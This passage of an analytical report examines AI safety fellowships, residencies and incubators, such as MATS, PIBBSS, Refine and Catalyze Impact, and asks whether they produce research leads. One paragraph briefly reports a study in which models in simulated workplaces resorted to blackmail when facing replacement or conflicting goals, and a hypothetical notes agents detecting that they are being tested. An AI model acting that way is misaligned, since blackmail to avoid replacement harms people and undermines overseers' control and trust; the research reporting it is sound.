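The number of new research directions the field loses this way depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. Anthropic designed its pilot for people who were unsure how to enter the field, and few of them were likely to found a research group that year. A job on a strong team is probably a gain for them and may lead to a leadership role later. The objection is stronger for fellows who already have their own research question and colleagues who want to work on it with them. Hobbhahn was roughly at that point when he left MATS and started Apollo Research, and an attractive job offer might have stopped him.

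The first Anthropic cohort was due to finish in September 2025, so its members have had only about a year to become leads. Anthropic publishes no count of former fellows who run teams or have founded groups. Its figures so far are much stronger evidence that the program trains and recruits researchers than that it produces leads.

### What a company could change

A company that wanted to produce more research leads could reserve some places for fellows who bring their own question. Mentors would advise them and criticize their plans but would not choose the topic. The company would get less work on its own priorities, and some projects would be worse than those its mentors would have pitched. People new to the field would probably do better to work on a mentor's project first and then propose their own. Anthropic mentions a possible extension of its four-month fellowship, which it could use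 for that second step.

The company could also fund fellows after the program. Those who turn down a job, or don't get one, lose their salary and computing power at once. Six more months of funding on Anthropic's terms would cost about $190,000 per person and give them time to apply for grants or find co-founders. The company would have to give up control over the research topic, perhaps by letting an independent non-profit judge the proposals and hold the money. Company grant calls are less suitable for these fellows because applicants generally need a developed plan and somewhere to do the work.

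Fellows at Anthropic seem to have considerable freedom to publish. The company wants public outputs, and some have been unflattering. In one project, fellows put 16 models into simulated workplaces and found that models from different companies resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. Fellows who rely on public tools can also continue their projects after they leave. But neither company says in its announcement who has the final say if it wants to delay or change a paper. A written promise that the fellow decides, with narrow exceptions for security, would settle this before a dispute arose.

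A company need not spend much to help fellows leave and found their own groups. Constellation has staff who work with people launching new AI safety organizations, so a company could start by introducing interested fellows to them. MATS has added a founding and field-building track to its autumn 2026 fellowship, and the fellowship's mentors across all tracks include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies could also let their researchers advise a former fellow's new group, or give the group computing credits. If the group plans to test the company's own models, it should get its funding elsewhere, since outsiders would have less reason to trust findings that the company had paid for. A company also loses a likely hire when it helps a strong fellow leave, so outside funders may have to be the first to offer this help.

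## Funding researchers to develop their own agendas

The fellowships at MATS, Astra and the AI companies mostly start people on a project that fits their mentor. A few programs instead pay researchers to pursue their own questions from the beginning. These programs suit people who can already do research and have a question in mind, but lack the time, money or institutional support to work on it. MATS has just launched a large program of this kind, and several smaller ones came before it.

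### The MATS Residency

MATS opened applications for its residency on August 25, 2026. The residency will take up to 30 people a year in three intakes. Applications for the first intake close on October 31, and shortlisted applicants have an interview or a paid work test in early December. Successful applicants start in early 2027, so the residency has no results yet. The first 12-month reviews cannot happen before early 2028, and two-year residents in the first intake will finish in 2029.

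Salaries for 30 residents would total between $4.65 million and $8.55 million a year. MATS also pays for computing, benefits and up to $25,000 in relocation costs per person. Residents spend at least a third of their time in its offices in Berkeley, London or Washington, DC.

Applicants submit a brief plan, a sample of their work and two references. They don't need a doctorate or publications, and referees can vouch for work that is confidential. According to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, applicants also answer a short question about what they would do if they weren't accepted. MATS could use the answers to estimate its own effect, especially if it later checked what narrowly rejected applicants went on to do.

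Residents choose one of three tracks. Bridge, which lasts 6 to 24 months, is for people with a strong record in another field. MATS hopes to hear from a range of applicants, including professors, diplomats, epidemiologists, specialists in liability law and researchers who have been making AI systems more capable. Bridge also accepts MATS alumni who temporarily cannot join a leading AI company. Newcomers get an orientation week, and the first block of work can be as short as six weeks if timing matters. A "Placement Desk" tracks job openings and writes referral letters, so many Bridge residents will probably join other people's teams. Professors on sabbatical are an exception because they already have students and a laboratory, and may become research leads in AI safety by changing their research questions.

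Anchor lasts one to two years and resembles a staff research job. MATS built it for engineers, evaluators and policy practitioners who do research but don't want a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. Applicants need two referees who have directly supervised or evaluated their work, and they describe their best evidence that they can take charge of an open-ended problem. MATS describes the track as one for researchers who know AI safety well, but tells applicants in its instructions that they don't need prior experience in the field.

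From the second block, Anchor residents check in with a peer every two weeks. Those making strong progress after 12 months enter an "Independence Pathway Review", which MATS describes only as feedback to guide the next 12 months. MATS has not published the criteria or said what happens to residents whose progress is weaker.

Incubation, which also lasts 6 to 24 months, is for people starting a new research agenda, alone or as a team. They may found an organization but don't have to. At least one team member needs research experience relevant to safety or other evidence of research ability. Co-founders in other roles are welcome. MATS does not want people who plan to extend an existing agenda.

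MATS requires more planning from founders than from other applicants. They explain what is new about their direction and how they will handle publication, including of findings that could help someone cause harm. They also submit a 90-day plan stating what they will test and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. The first block ends with a Funding Evaluation Workshop, and the program's advisors may recommend a project to funders. A typical block lasts 12 weeks, so the 90-day plan ends at about the time MATS and potential funders first judge the work. This arrangement is sensible because founders have to define failure before they have spent months on an idea, and MATS offers to help them wind a project down in an orderly way as well as launch it.

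On every track, residents agree on an individual plan with MATS within two weeks of starting. At the end of each block, they submit a "Milestone Package" describing the work completed, the evidence produced and the objectives for the next block. According to MATS, the outside advisors on the review panel may recommend whether a resident's support should continue. Residents therefore choose their own research questions, but people who can influence their funding read their results about every three months.

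These reviews could discourage slow work. Residents who fear losing support may choose questions that produce something visible in 12 weeks over the foundational questions MATS asks for, which take years. MATS does say that residents should be able to take risks and that not every project will reach its original goal. It could make this more credible by publishing examples of negative results or well-argued changes of direction that a panel accepted as good progress.

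### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

In 2022, Adam Shimi, who worked at the London AI safety company Conjecture, ran a similar but much smaller program called Refine. It was a three-month incubator, run with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and it aimed to produce research directions rather than the organizations most incubators produce. Shimi wanted more conceptual researchers, who study what the problem of controlling advanced AI consists of and what would count as a solution.

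Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes the design. Shimi looked first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for knowledge of the field. Of the five people he chose, two knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on the particular difficulties of AI safety research.

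For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly proposed an idea and discussed it with Shimi. They looked at its assumptions, its limits and what they could learn from its mistakes. If they saw no good way to improve it, the participant wrote it up and began another; otherwise, the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Shimi acted as a "generalist mentor", someone who could criticize almost any approach without steering people towards his own.

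In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi wrote that he had aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas" and that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still working out an agenda, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one felt unready to work on the problem directly. The participants had also published about 25 posts on a specialist forum, and all said the program was more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

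Shimi's target was harder to meet than the first test of a research lead, which is choosing one's own questions. Two of the five had passed that test, and a third might soon have done so. He did not report whether any of them controlled a budget or directed other people.

He blamed recruitment first. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were similar in many ways, and he thought he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generated ideas, and changed their minds after mistakes. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these four traits. He also thought the program should have begun with a broad survey of existing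 work and exercises in finding its flaws.

Shimi's account is unusually candid, but he was judging a program he ran himself, and a single cohort of five is too small to show which of his explanations is right. Ten weeks was also very little time to invent a new agenda. Someone who already had all four traits might have needed a year's salary more than a program.

He did not plan a second cohort. He had come to suspect that creating more researchers only postponed the question of what they should work on, and he wanted to tackle that question himself. He also thought that MATS was doing well and seemed open to some of his ideas.

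At least one participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later had a large influence on someone else's agenda. He became director of strategy and outreach at Timaeus. PIBBSS, which he advises, credits him with finding the mathematician Daniel Murfet and so with originating developmental interpretability. Other accounts credit Hoogland or Murfet. Gietelink Oldenziel may have done more for the field by recruiting Murfet than he would have by developing a new agenda of his own, but this would not have counted toward Shimi's target.

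### PIBBSS and the people Refine did not reach

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has had more success recruiting from distant fields. Nora Ammann and a colleague founded it in 2021 to bring researchers in areas such as neuroscience, ecology and law into AI safety. The organization now goes by Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

PIBBSS has run two programs that give researchers different degrees of independence. In the fellowship, which began in 2022, researchers from other fields work with a mentor for about three months. Most have a doctorate or are working on one. Applicants don't need to propose a project, because PIBBSS helps them find a mentor and develop a project during the interviews. In the affiliate program, which began in early 2024, researchers developed their own agendas. PIBBSS looked for people who already understood the risks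 from AI, had shown good research judgment and could manage themselves. Affiliates typically spoke to a contact person every two weeks, wrote a quarterly report and attended retreats. After six months, PIBBSS decided whether to extend their funding to a year, and it hoped to host some of them permanently.

PIBBSS said in a funding appeal that it aimed "to produce new research leads which are pursuing novel bets", partly to relieve the shortage of mentors. By then it was supporting six affiliates. The clearest success is Adam Shai, who was an experimental neuroscientist with a doctorate from Caltech and over a decade of research experience, most recently at Stanford. He founded Simplex, which uses computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, to study what happens inside neural networks. He was soon preparing to supervise MATS fellows. Simplex is now part of the research institute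 Astera. MATS also lists it among the organizations its fellows co-founded, so it could be counted twice, as could Apollo Research.

Other participants already held senior positions when they arrived. Fernando Rosas, an affiliate, had written more than 125 peer-reviewed articles. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, used his fellowship to begin work on how liability law could make AI companies pay for the risks they create. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor, planned to direct his students and postdoctoral researchers towards AI safety after the fellowship.

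Such people could already choose questions, and some had people to work on them. PIBBSS mainly gave them a reason and an opportunity to change subject. This is probably cheaper than training a lead from scratch. PIBBSS estimated that one more fellow cost about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate about $50,000 for six. The results are weak evidence about whether a program can teach judgment to someone who lacks it, so a funder should instead ask whether these researchers would have turned to AI safety anyway and whether they stayed.

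*Why I funded PIBBSS* supports funding PIBBSS alongside MATS. It argues that most MATS fellows are iterators, so the field also needs a program that develops connectors over a longer period and accepts that more of its attempts will fail.

PIBBSS later gave affiliates lower priority, and by January 2025 it planned to use small donations to fund more fellows before adding affiliates. Its programs in 2026 included mentored fellowships and two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto, which PrincInt shares with the Fields Institute, a mathematics center. The fellowship had produced over 73 alumni by mid-2026. PIBBSS says they have gone to places including Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google, and that some started organizations. It doesn't say how many did each, so its figures don't show how many alumni lead research.

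### Iliad and Constellation

In early 2026, PIBBSS ran a residency in London with Iliad, an organization that applies mathematics to AI safety. Residents were to spend six weeks writing a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to philanthropic and government funders. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* says the organizers wanted residents to win 6 to 24 months of funding for a new group or another research project.

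The residency was mainly for people with doctorates in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, or with similar experience. Each resident had a mentor. The organizers suggested 35 topics and marked more than half of them as more developed. A resident who picked one of these might join an existing team. The other topics were largely open.

Writing a proposal is good practice for a future lead, because the researcher has to defend a question, a method and a budget. But six weeks gives a newcomer little time to discover that the question is bad. A strong mathematician could win funding with a persuasive proposal before anyone had tested its main idea.

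Iliad soon replaced the residency with a month-long course and a three-month mentored fellowship. Its *Announcing* said that three months would give fellows enough time for substantial research. Iliad did not report how many residents had submitted proposals or won money. For autumn 2026 it chose applicants by "estimated mathematical strength", then added three more fellowship cohorts to start before the end of the year. Iliad explained that powerful AI might arrive soon and that it wanted to bring people into the field quickly. This may well be a good reason to train more mathematicians, but the change moves the program away from founding groups.

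Constellation, which runs Astra, has also offered a residency with more independence and less structure. It describes the residency as a year-long salaried position in which experienced researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs pursue self-directed work in one of its focus areas. Constellation does not say how many residents it has had or what they did afterwards.

The main benefit of Constellation's visiting fellowship is contact with other researchers rather than money. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, visitors must already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it, and they continue that work in Berkeley alongside more than 100 other researchers. Constellation takes a new cohort each quarter and sets no compulsory activities. Visitors may stay up to six months in any two-year period, and Constellation may arrange a paid residency for someone who cannot afford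 to come. A grantee who works alone might find a first collaborator there, but Constellation publishes no figures on how often this happens.

| Program | Length | Support | Places | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 3 months | Stipend, travel and housing | 5 | Participant |
| PIBBSS affiliate program, at launch | 6 months, extendable to 12 | $5,000 a month, more for exceptional people | 2 to 6 expected | Affiliate |
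| PIBBSS fellowship, winter 2026–27 | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, housing, a return flight and workday meals | About 20 | Fellow and mentor |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency, 2026 | 6 weeks | $6,000 to $15,000 | Not stated | Resident, with a mentor |
| Constellation residency | 1 year | Salary, amount not stated | Not stated | Resident |
| Constellation visiting fellowship | 3 to 6 months | Travel, housing and meals, but no stipend | Not stated | Visitor |
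| MATS Residency, from 2027 | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | Up to 30 a year | Resident |

### What people learn from a mentor

Shimi designed Refine partly as an alternative to MATS, which he described as an "accelerated PhD". He thought that newcomers who learn from an established researcher absorb that person's assumptions about what the problem is, which makes it hard for them to explore very different approaches. Conjecture added that using generalist mentors would save the time of specialists, who were scarce.

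People who favor apprenticeship reply that researchers learn judgment by doing good projects under someone who already has it. In 2023, a software engineer questioned whether this could work in a short program. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (SERI MATS is an earlier name for MATS) observed that university students learn how to do science by "osmosis" from their advisors. Students have years to do this, while MATS fellows have months. The result also depends heavily on how well the advisor understands scientific method. The engineer asked MATS to teach the philosophy of science, research methods and research strategy directly, having found little on these subjects in the previous cohort's seminars beyond a debate about interpretability and a session on technical writing.

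MATS answered that it already taught more than the mentors' own agendas. It wanted fellows to develop breadth, depth and originality: to survey a field and notice gaps, to form and test hypotheses, and to work backwards from a threat to a useful question. It had run workshops on research strategy, and its staff advised fellows individually on it. But mentors had the final say over which projects they offered and how they supervised them. MATS's stated aims included creating new organizations as well as preparing people for jobs in existing ones. The engineer accepted that MATS already did most of what the letter proposed.

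Neither side in that exchange wanted as many new agendas as possible. MATS said it did not endorse "maximizing originality". The engineer disagreed with Shimi and thought the field should develop perhaps five to seven approaches, or fewer. Someone can therefore want programs to teach judgment directly without wanting every fellow to invent an agenda.

Other readers defended learning by practice. One argued that software engineers can run experiments very quickly, which makes it harder for them to stay wrong. Another pointed out that students in established sciences often improve by spending years on toy problems that no serious researcher would choose. These are good reasons to give newcomers a well-chosen project, but they don't fully explain how someone who has only solved assigned problems learns to find a new one. Most of the MATS fellows who answered the 2024 exit survey were still uncertain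 about which agendas were promising.

Shimi's worry about inherited assumptions is plausible, but the cases described so far do not fit it neatly. Hoogland had a specialist mentor at MATS and still left for a very different subject. Refine's participants had no specialist mentor, yet those with their own ideas stayed fairly close to established approaches. They may have picked up assumptions from their reading. Before Refine began, Shimi assigned them posts by five established researchers, two of whom had agreed to judge some of the results. If newcomers absorb assumptions from the whole field, replacing their mentors will not help much. Recruiting people who have spent ten years in another discipline, as PIBBSS did with Shai, might help more.

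Programs have tended to move towards mentoring over time. A participant in the first MATS pilot, in 2021–22, remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds. Refine closed, PIBBSS prioritized fellows over affiliates, and Iliad turned a residency focused on proposals into a mentored fellowship. This is only weak evidence that mentoring works better, since mentored places may be easier to fill and to explain to donors. The MATS Residency moves away from mentoring, but MATS offers it to experienced researchers and keeps its mentored fellowship for everyone else.

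The residency will allow a better comparison. In a few years, MATS could calculate the share of each former fellow's topics that their mentor was not working on, and the same share for residents and their most frequent advisors. It would have to compare fellows and residents with similar experience, because residents will start with more.

### One researcher's first year in each design

Suppose an engineer has spent eight years certifying flight-control software and has published several papers on how safety arguments fail. She suspects that the arguments regulators accept for aircraft would not cover important faults in groups of AI agents, because an error in one agent can spread through its messages to the others. She could apply for a MATS fellowship or the residency's Incubation track.

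If she chooses the fellowship, she first decides which mentor to apply to. No mentor offers her question, so she picks one who studies whether a single agent will sabotage its task, which settles her topic for the next ten to twelve weeks. The mentor suggests an experiment, and she decides how to build it, which results to check and when to ask for help. In the second week, the mentor notices that her agents can detect that they are being tested, which saves her from collecting a month of useless data.

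By the end of the main program, she has a promising result and half a paper. For the extension, she could propose returning to her question about groups of agents, but she chooses to finish the paper because it is close to done and would help her find a job. Most of the 2024 fellows made a similar choice. Six months later she has a publication, much better machine-learning skills and a respected researcher who will recommend her. She has not yet tested her original idea, raised money or directed anyone else's work.

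The residency requires her to make harder decisions before she arrives. Under her 90-day plan, she will build ten small groups of agents, plant faults in them, and ask two certification experts to examine each group using their methods for aircraft. She will continue if the experts miss most of the faults, and stop if they find nearly all of them, because that would mean the existing methods work.

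In the fifth week, she realizes that her simulated agents exchange too few messages for faults to spread. An experienced mentor might have seen this on the first day. She can ask an advisor if she knows whom to ask, but she must decide for herself whether to rebuild the simulations or use fewer of them, and she rebuilds six.

At the end of the block, the experts have found about half the faults, a result her plan doesn't cover. She notices that they mostly missed faults that could spread only with three or more agents. She could treat this as a new, narrower question or as an excuse to keep going. She has to choose, defend the choice to the review panel, and then explain to funders at the workshop why a half-finished idea deserves money.

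If they are interested, she spends the rest of the year deciding how much money to ask for, whether to hire a programmer, and how much detail about the planted faults she can safely publish. By the twelfth month she may have a small group and a question that nobody assigned to her. Or she may have found in the second block that a simple change to the aircraft methods catches the remaining faults. In that case she would leave with a careful report on why she stopped, no mentor to recommend her, and a few weeks of support while she looks for work. Whether the year helps her career would then depend on whether employers and funders see that report as evidence of good judgment.

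## Incubating founders of new research organizations

A researcher may finish a residency with a good question but no organization that can hire people to work on it. Incubators aim to help participants found one, while the Incubation track of the MATS Residency makes this optional. The best-documented incubator in AI safety is Catalyze Impact, a small non-profit whose pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and supported eleven organizations.

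In its 2023 proposal for the pilot, Catalyze Impact argued that AI safety had too few research jobs, so talented people worked alone or left for other fields, and few senior researchers joined from outside. It said existing organizations were not growing fast enough to absorb them, often because growth is hard and not always the best choice. Catalyze wanted $635,000 to support up to 20 people for three months, or about $32,000 each, close to PIBBSS's estimate for one fellow. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and planned a smaller version, with one month in London instead of two.

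### Finding founders

Catalyze Impact looked for people with technical experience, generalists who had run operations or founded something, and all-rounders with some of both. Applicants needed a preliminary research plan or a willingness to work with someone who had one. These criteria are reasonable for staffing a new organization, but they admit people who will never choose a research question. A funder who wants research leads should check that at least one founder will supply the research questions.

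Ryan Kidd of MATS gave Catalyze Impact about $15,000 to keep going while it applied for larger grants. In a comment on its proposal, he wrote that many MATS fellows wanted to start organizations, but most had no entrepreneurial experience and knew few suitable co-founders. He also worried that the field might not yet have enough strong researchers to lead many new groups, and recommended a small trial first. Kidd was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, and he pointed out that funders might judge MATS by the organizations its alumni founded.

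Over 200 people applied to the pilot, but Catalyze Impact (2025) said that funding existed and that the main bottleneck was a shortage of talented founders. MATS's *Founding and Field Building* makes a similar case for the track MATS added in autumn 2026, arguing that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them and that money is arriving faster than organizations can use it.

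The streams within that track lead to quite different jobs. A mentor at BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, gives fellows one or two weeks to decide what to build and the rest of the program to build it. Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and invests in companies, gives founders full freedom and expects rough ideas, not finished pitches. MATS also lists a project in which generalists search Halcyon's records of thousands of people for matches for the companies it backs. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that works on the interests of AI systems, wants help with events and operations. The matching and operations jobs may be valuable, but they don't give fellows practice at choosing research questions. The first cohort started on September 28, 2026, so it has no results yet.

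Constellation recruits founders later, requiring applicants to its Founders Residency to have already settled on what to build. The residency gives three to six teams six months in Constellation's Berkeley building. Constellation thinks people who are exploring ideas have plenty of support, while those who have a plan but few hires or contacts have too little. It directs anyone still exploring to the Astra Fellowship.

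An incubator that admits the wrong founders will probably notice once they start work. A researcher who keeps putting off decisions about hiring and budgets may be happier leading a project in someone else's organization. A team of generalists who keep asking their mentors what to study needs a researcher, and more fundraising training won't help.

### Matching and testing co-founders

Catalyze put poor fit between co-founders first among the reasons an organization might fail. In November and December, participants worked on joint projects online, developing their research plans and learning how well they worked together. Each participant then decided whether to continue with their co-founder, and Catalyze decided whether the pair was ready. Those who went on spent January together in London, where they could get advice, meet funders and apply for a stipend.

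The program was built around finding a co-founder, but it evidently let many people continue without one. When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations after the program, it named only one founder for at least seven of them. A few of these had other people involved. Live Theory's founder, for instance, wanted money for about four researchers and developers who already spent much of their time on the work.

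Some founders found partners later. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, who appeared in that announcement with separate organizations, later founded Coordinal Research together, and Mehta partly credited the program's matching. Jai Dhyani started Luthien alone, but it had a second founder by early 2026. Two months of online projects may have been too short for choosing a cofounder, and Hobbhahn's suggestion of a half-year trial looks sensible.

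Participants rated the in-person phase in London more highly than the online phase. After the online phase, 66 percent said it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the in-person phase, 85 percent said the same of it. But the second group had passed a selection step, and people whose partnerships had failed may have left before they could answer.

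Founders who agree on the mission can still disagree about the work. An incubator could ask each of them separately what the first employee should do and what result would make them drop the plan. It is better to discover large differences in their answers before they hire that employee.

### Deciding what the organization will study

Catalyze proposed having a panel of experts with diverse opinions judge research directions. The criteria were a clear path to impact, room to grow, and how promising the panel found the direction.

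A reader named Joe commented on Catalyze Impact's 2023 announcement, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*. He agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but said it did not follow that helping people start them would make the world better. He argued that an organization's value depends heavily on its direction, can vary by a couple of orders of magnitude, and can be negative. He thought an incubator would find it much easier to pick teams that work efficiently than teams that have chosen a good direction, because there is hardly any reliable feedback on the most important kinds of progress. He concluded that making it easier to start any kind of organization mostly produces more of the kinds that are already easy to start.

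Joe suggested spending more effort on people whose ideas are hard to explain. He also objected to Hobbhahn's advice that a new group could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work, because it left out time to understand the problem and form a new approach, which he thought mattered most. Catalyze called some of his points valid and promised to consider them.

The pilot cohort only partly fits Joe's prediction. Live Theory wanted to use AI to create theories that adapt to their context, Netholabs was recording the brains of freely moving mice, and Aintelope hoped to learn about AI safety from biological instincts such as fear and maternal bonding. An incubator that admitted only obvious ideas would have rejected all three. But of the three promising organizations that Catalyze later highlighted in a progress report, two worked on AI control, which Redwood Research had already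 developed, and one automates existing research agendas. These are the kind of organizations Joe expected to do well, though three examples chosen by the incubator itself are weak evidence.

A new research group can pursue a poor direction for a long time without anyone noticing, because it may still publish on schedule and meet its hiring targets. Engagement from other researchers is a better sign of a good direction. If they have not tried the group's methods or argued with its results after a year, an adviser should ask whether its research question was worth choosing.

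### Choosing between a non-profit and a company

Catalyze let founders choose between a company and a non-profit. Three of the eleven had set up companies or planned to, while most of the others were non-profits or expected to become one. Two of these choices changed quickly. Thibodeau chose a public benefit corporation because he thought it would grow faster, but Coordinal, the organization he then founded with Mehta, is a non-profit. Luthien started as a non-profit, but its *Theory of Change* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation.

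A company can raise money from investors and charge customers. Seldon Lab, a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco, helps startups that sell ways to secure or check AI systems. It reports that its first batch of companies raised over $10 million and made sales to Anthropic and xAI. Six more teams, including Luthien, were due to present to investors and others in April 2026. Luthien is suited to being a company because it is turning existing research into software that other organizations can use. A group trying to understand how models form goals would have little to sell for years, and its investors would have good reason to push it towards other work.

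How founders spend their time tends to show whether they chose the wrong legal form. If a company's researchers keep giving up their own questions to meet customers' requests, it might have done better as a non-profit. A non-profit should probably consider becoming a company if customers want to pay it for support and donors wonder why it needs grants.

A company founded for safety may also end up making AI more capable. One reader of the 2023 announcement claimed that all the leading AI companies had started as attempts to found safety organizations. Another disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic planned from the start to build large models. Catalyze Impact replied that it would select founders for their motives, help them write a charter that made it legally harder to abandon the mission, and advise them on investors and board members. Founders will find it easiest to adopt such a charter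 before they need outside funding.

### Raising the first money

To fund non-profits, Catalyze Impact set up a circle of donors who could each give at least $15,000 a year. It expected new organizations to need roughly $50,000 to $300,000, and planned about two funding rounds a year with three to six proposals each. Members could choose which proposals to fund or leave the decision to independent experts, and they were not required to give. Catalyze set up a separate network for investors with at least $20,000 a year to invest.

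In an update to its original proposal, Catalyze Impact reported that Luthien had received nearly $190,000 through the circle, Coordinal $110,000, and Wiser Human, which tests safeguards for AI agents, $15,000. Luthien had wanted $500,000 and Wiser Human $400,000. The proposal's target was for at least 30 percent of the organizations, or four of the eleven, to raise over $1 million each within a year. Catalyze reported the three amounts, which total about $315,000, within months of the program, so they don't show whether it met the target.

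Most of Luthien's money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Dhyani listed $150,000 from that fund, $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the remainder from individuals who gave roughly $5,000 to $20,000 each. So an established funder could have found Luthien without the circle, though the introduction may have made the grant quicker.

Small grants also limit what founders can attempt. At the $7,680 a month that MATS pays fellows during an extension, $110,000 would support two founders for about seven months, with nothing left for computing. Joe had warned in his comment that a group given six months of money to look for a new approach would know that it might cease to exist if it chose a risky one. He thought exploration realistically required at least two years of guaranteed funding, and suggested that a funder unsure about the organization could commit to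 the people for longer. At the MATS rate, two founders would need almost $370,000 for two years, which is more than the top of the circle's range.

Constellation doesn't give money to the founders it incubates or take a share of their companies. It expects most teams to arrive with funding, and it can introduce the rest to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. This arrangement seems to suit teams that already have a plan better than people still looking for one.

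A founder who has raised too little starts writing the next grant application almost as soon as the first grant arrives, and chooses projects that will look finished by that application's deadline. Dhyani wrote on his fundraising page that "funding extends runway."

### Where the eleven organizations stand

The table classifies each organization by the work it described in early 2025. Some could fit two categories. For example, Lyra's plan to automate research could equally count as a product or as research.

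| Organization | Planned work | Type | Money sought | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Modeling threats and testing safeguards | Research | $400,000 | Raised $15,000 by 2025 |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | Research | $100,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents over days or weeks | Research | $50,000 to $200,000 | Unclear |
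| Live Theory | New research methods | Research | $100,000 to $500,000 | Unclear |
| Aintelope | Brain-inspired safety mechanisms | Research | $475,000 | Unclear |
| Netholabs | Brain recordings for emulation | Research | Not stated | Unclear |
| Unnamed (Thibodeau) | Platform for safety researchers | Product | $400,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal |
| Luthien | Software for AI control | Product | $500,000 | Became a company; in Seldon's 2026 batch |
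| TamperSec | Tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | Product | Up to $2 million | Probably active in September 2025 |
| More Light | Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | Policy | $700,000 | Unclear |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company staff | Field-building | $264,000 | A founder turned to communications |

Luthien is the only organization with a clear record of activity in 2026. TamperSec's entry is based on a general statement in Catalyze's 2025 hiring post that its organizations were working on challenges including hardware security. Some of the five marked "unclear" may be doing well, and others may have closed. Catalyze's progress report mentions no closures, but an account of any that occurred could help future founders.

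Five of the eleven were products, policy work or field-building, and would not necessarily have given a researcher a new agenda to lead even if all eleven had thrived. Similarly, the incubator that Talos Network is piloting for AI policy organizations in Europe could fill an important gap without adding any research leads.

Four of the six research organizations clearly involved more than one person: Wiser Human, Netholabs, Live Theory and Aintelope. They are the most likely to have had a founder who directed other people's work, although co-founders may have worked as equals. Mehta and Thibodeau planned to rely heavily on AI agents, and Thibodeau expected over 99 percent of his employees to be AIs. Agents may well increase what a small group can do, but they don't count towards the third test of a research lead, which requires directing another person, and they create no jobs for the researchers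 Catalyze was worried about.

Participants estimated that the program had sped up their founding by about 11 months on average. In its 2025 hiring post, Catalyze instead writes that the program "either enabled the founding" of an organization or sped up progress by that average. It is unclear what number, if any, went into the average for participants who would never have founded anything otherwise. The estimates are also guesses by people who had just received help and hoped for more.

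It is hard to separate one program's effect from another's when several have supported the same founder. TamperSec's founder was working on it full-time from September 2024, before Catalyze's program began, and also had support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Entrepreneur First's program for defensive technology. Dhyani had been a MATS fellow before Catalyze and Seldon supported Luthien. Catalyze had over 200 applicants, so it could help estimate its own effect by checking how many of those it narrowly rejected started an organization anyway, and how soon.

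An incubator also has to decide when to stop helping. Constellation reviews each team around the fourth month and ends the residency with a conversation about what comes next. That conversation would be a natural time to discuss closing the organization. Founders could make closing easier by setting aside enough money at the start to pay staff for a month or two while they look for other work.

### Whether a research lead should found an organization

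Founders can hire the people they want and change direction without persuading a manager. If their organization grows, it also creates jobs for others. Kidd hoped that more organizations would let the field try many neglected ideas at once. *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting AI safety organizations, explains why existing groups don't simply expand by linking to an essay arguing that extra layers of middle management tend to damage organizations.

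A founder has to find money, keep accounts, write contracts and report to donors. Much of this work takes about as long for three people as for nine. Suppose it takes 20 hours a week in a group of three and 30 in a group of nine. Three groups of three would then spend 60 hours a week on it, twice as much as one group of nine. In a research group, many of those hours come from the founder, who may be its best researcher. Dhyani had been an engineer at Meta and had co-written a well-regarded test of AI research ability, but he said he had "no idea how to build a company or a non-profit" when he joined Catalyze.

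Fiscal sponsorship removes part of this burden. *Founder Toolkit* lists several sponsors, including Ashgro, which works specifically with AI safety projects. Apollo Research began under a sponsor, and Anchor Research planned to operate through one in the United States. The founder still has to raise the money and manage the staff.

A co-founder who handles operations can do more, as Stan van Wingerden did at Timaeus. He also joined the board of Catalyze, which tried to form teams with the same mix of skills. The drawback is another salary. At the MATS rate, Coordinal's $110,000 would have paid one person for about 14 months, or two people for about seven. An operations co-founder is therefore easier to justify once a group has enough money to hire researchers.

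Larger institutes can also host a new group. Constellation's building houses more than 25 organizations. Each team in its Founders Residency can bring up to four people and gets desks, meals, help with hiring and regular advice from a staff member. Constellation does not do the teams' accounting or provide them with a legal entity, and most leave after six months. Simplex went further by becoming part of Astera. A host like Astera can take over most of a group's administration, but it also gains influence over the group's budget and possibly its research.

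Many researchers would do better to join an existing organization than to found one, if it let them pick their own questions and hire at least one person. They should try to negotiate these terms before registering a new organization. The agreement should state who decides what the group studies, how much money the group controls, and whether the researcher can take the project elsewhere if the host changes its mind.

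## Seeding new research groups through open grant calls

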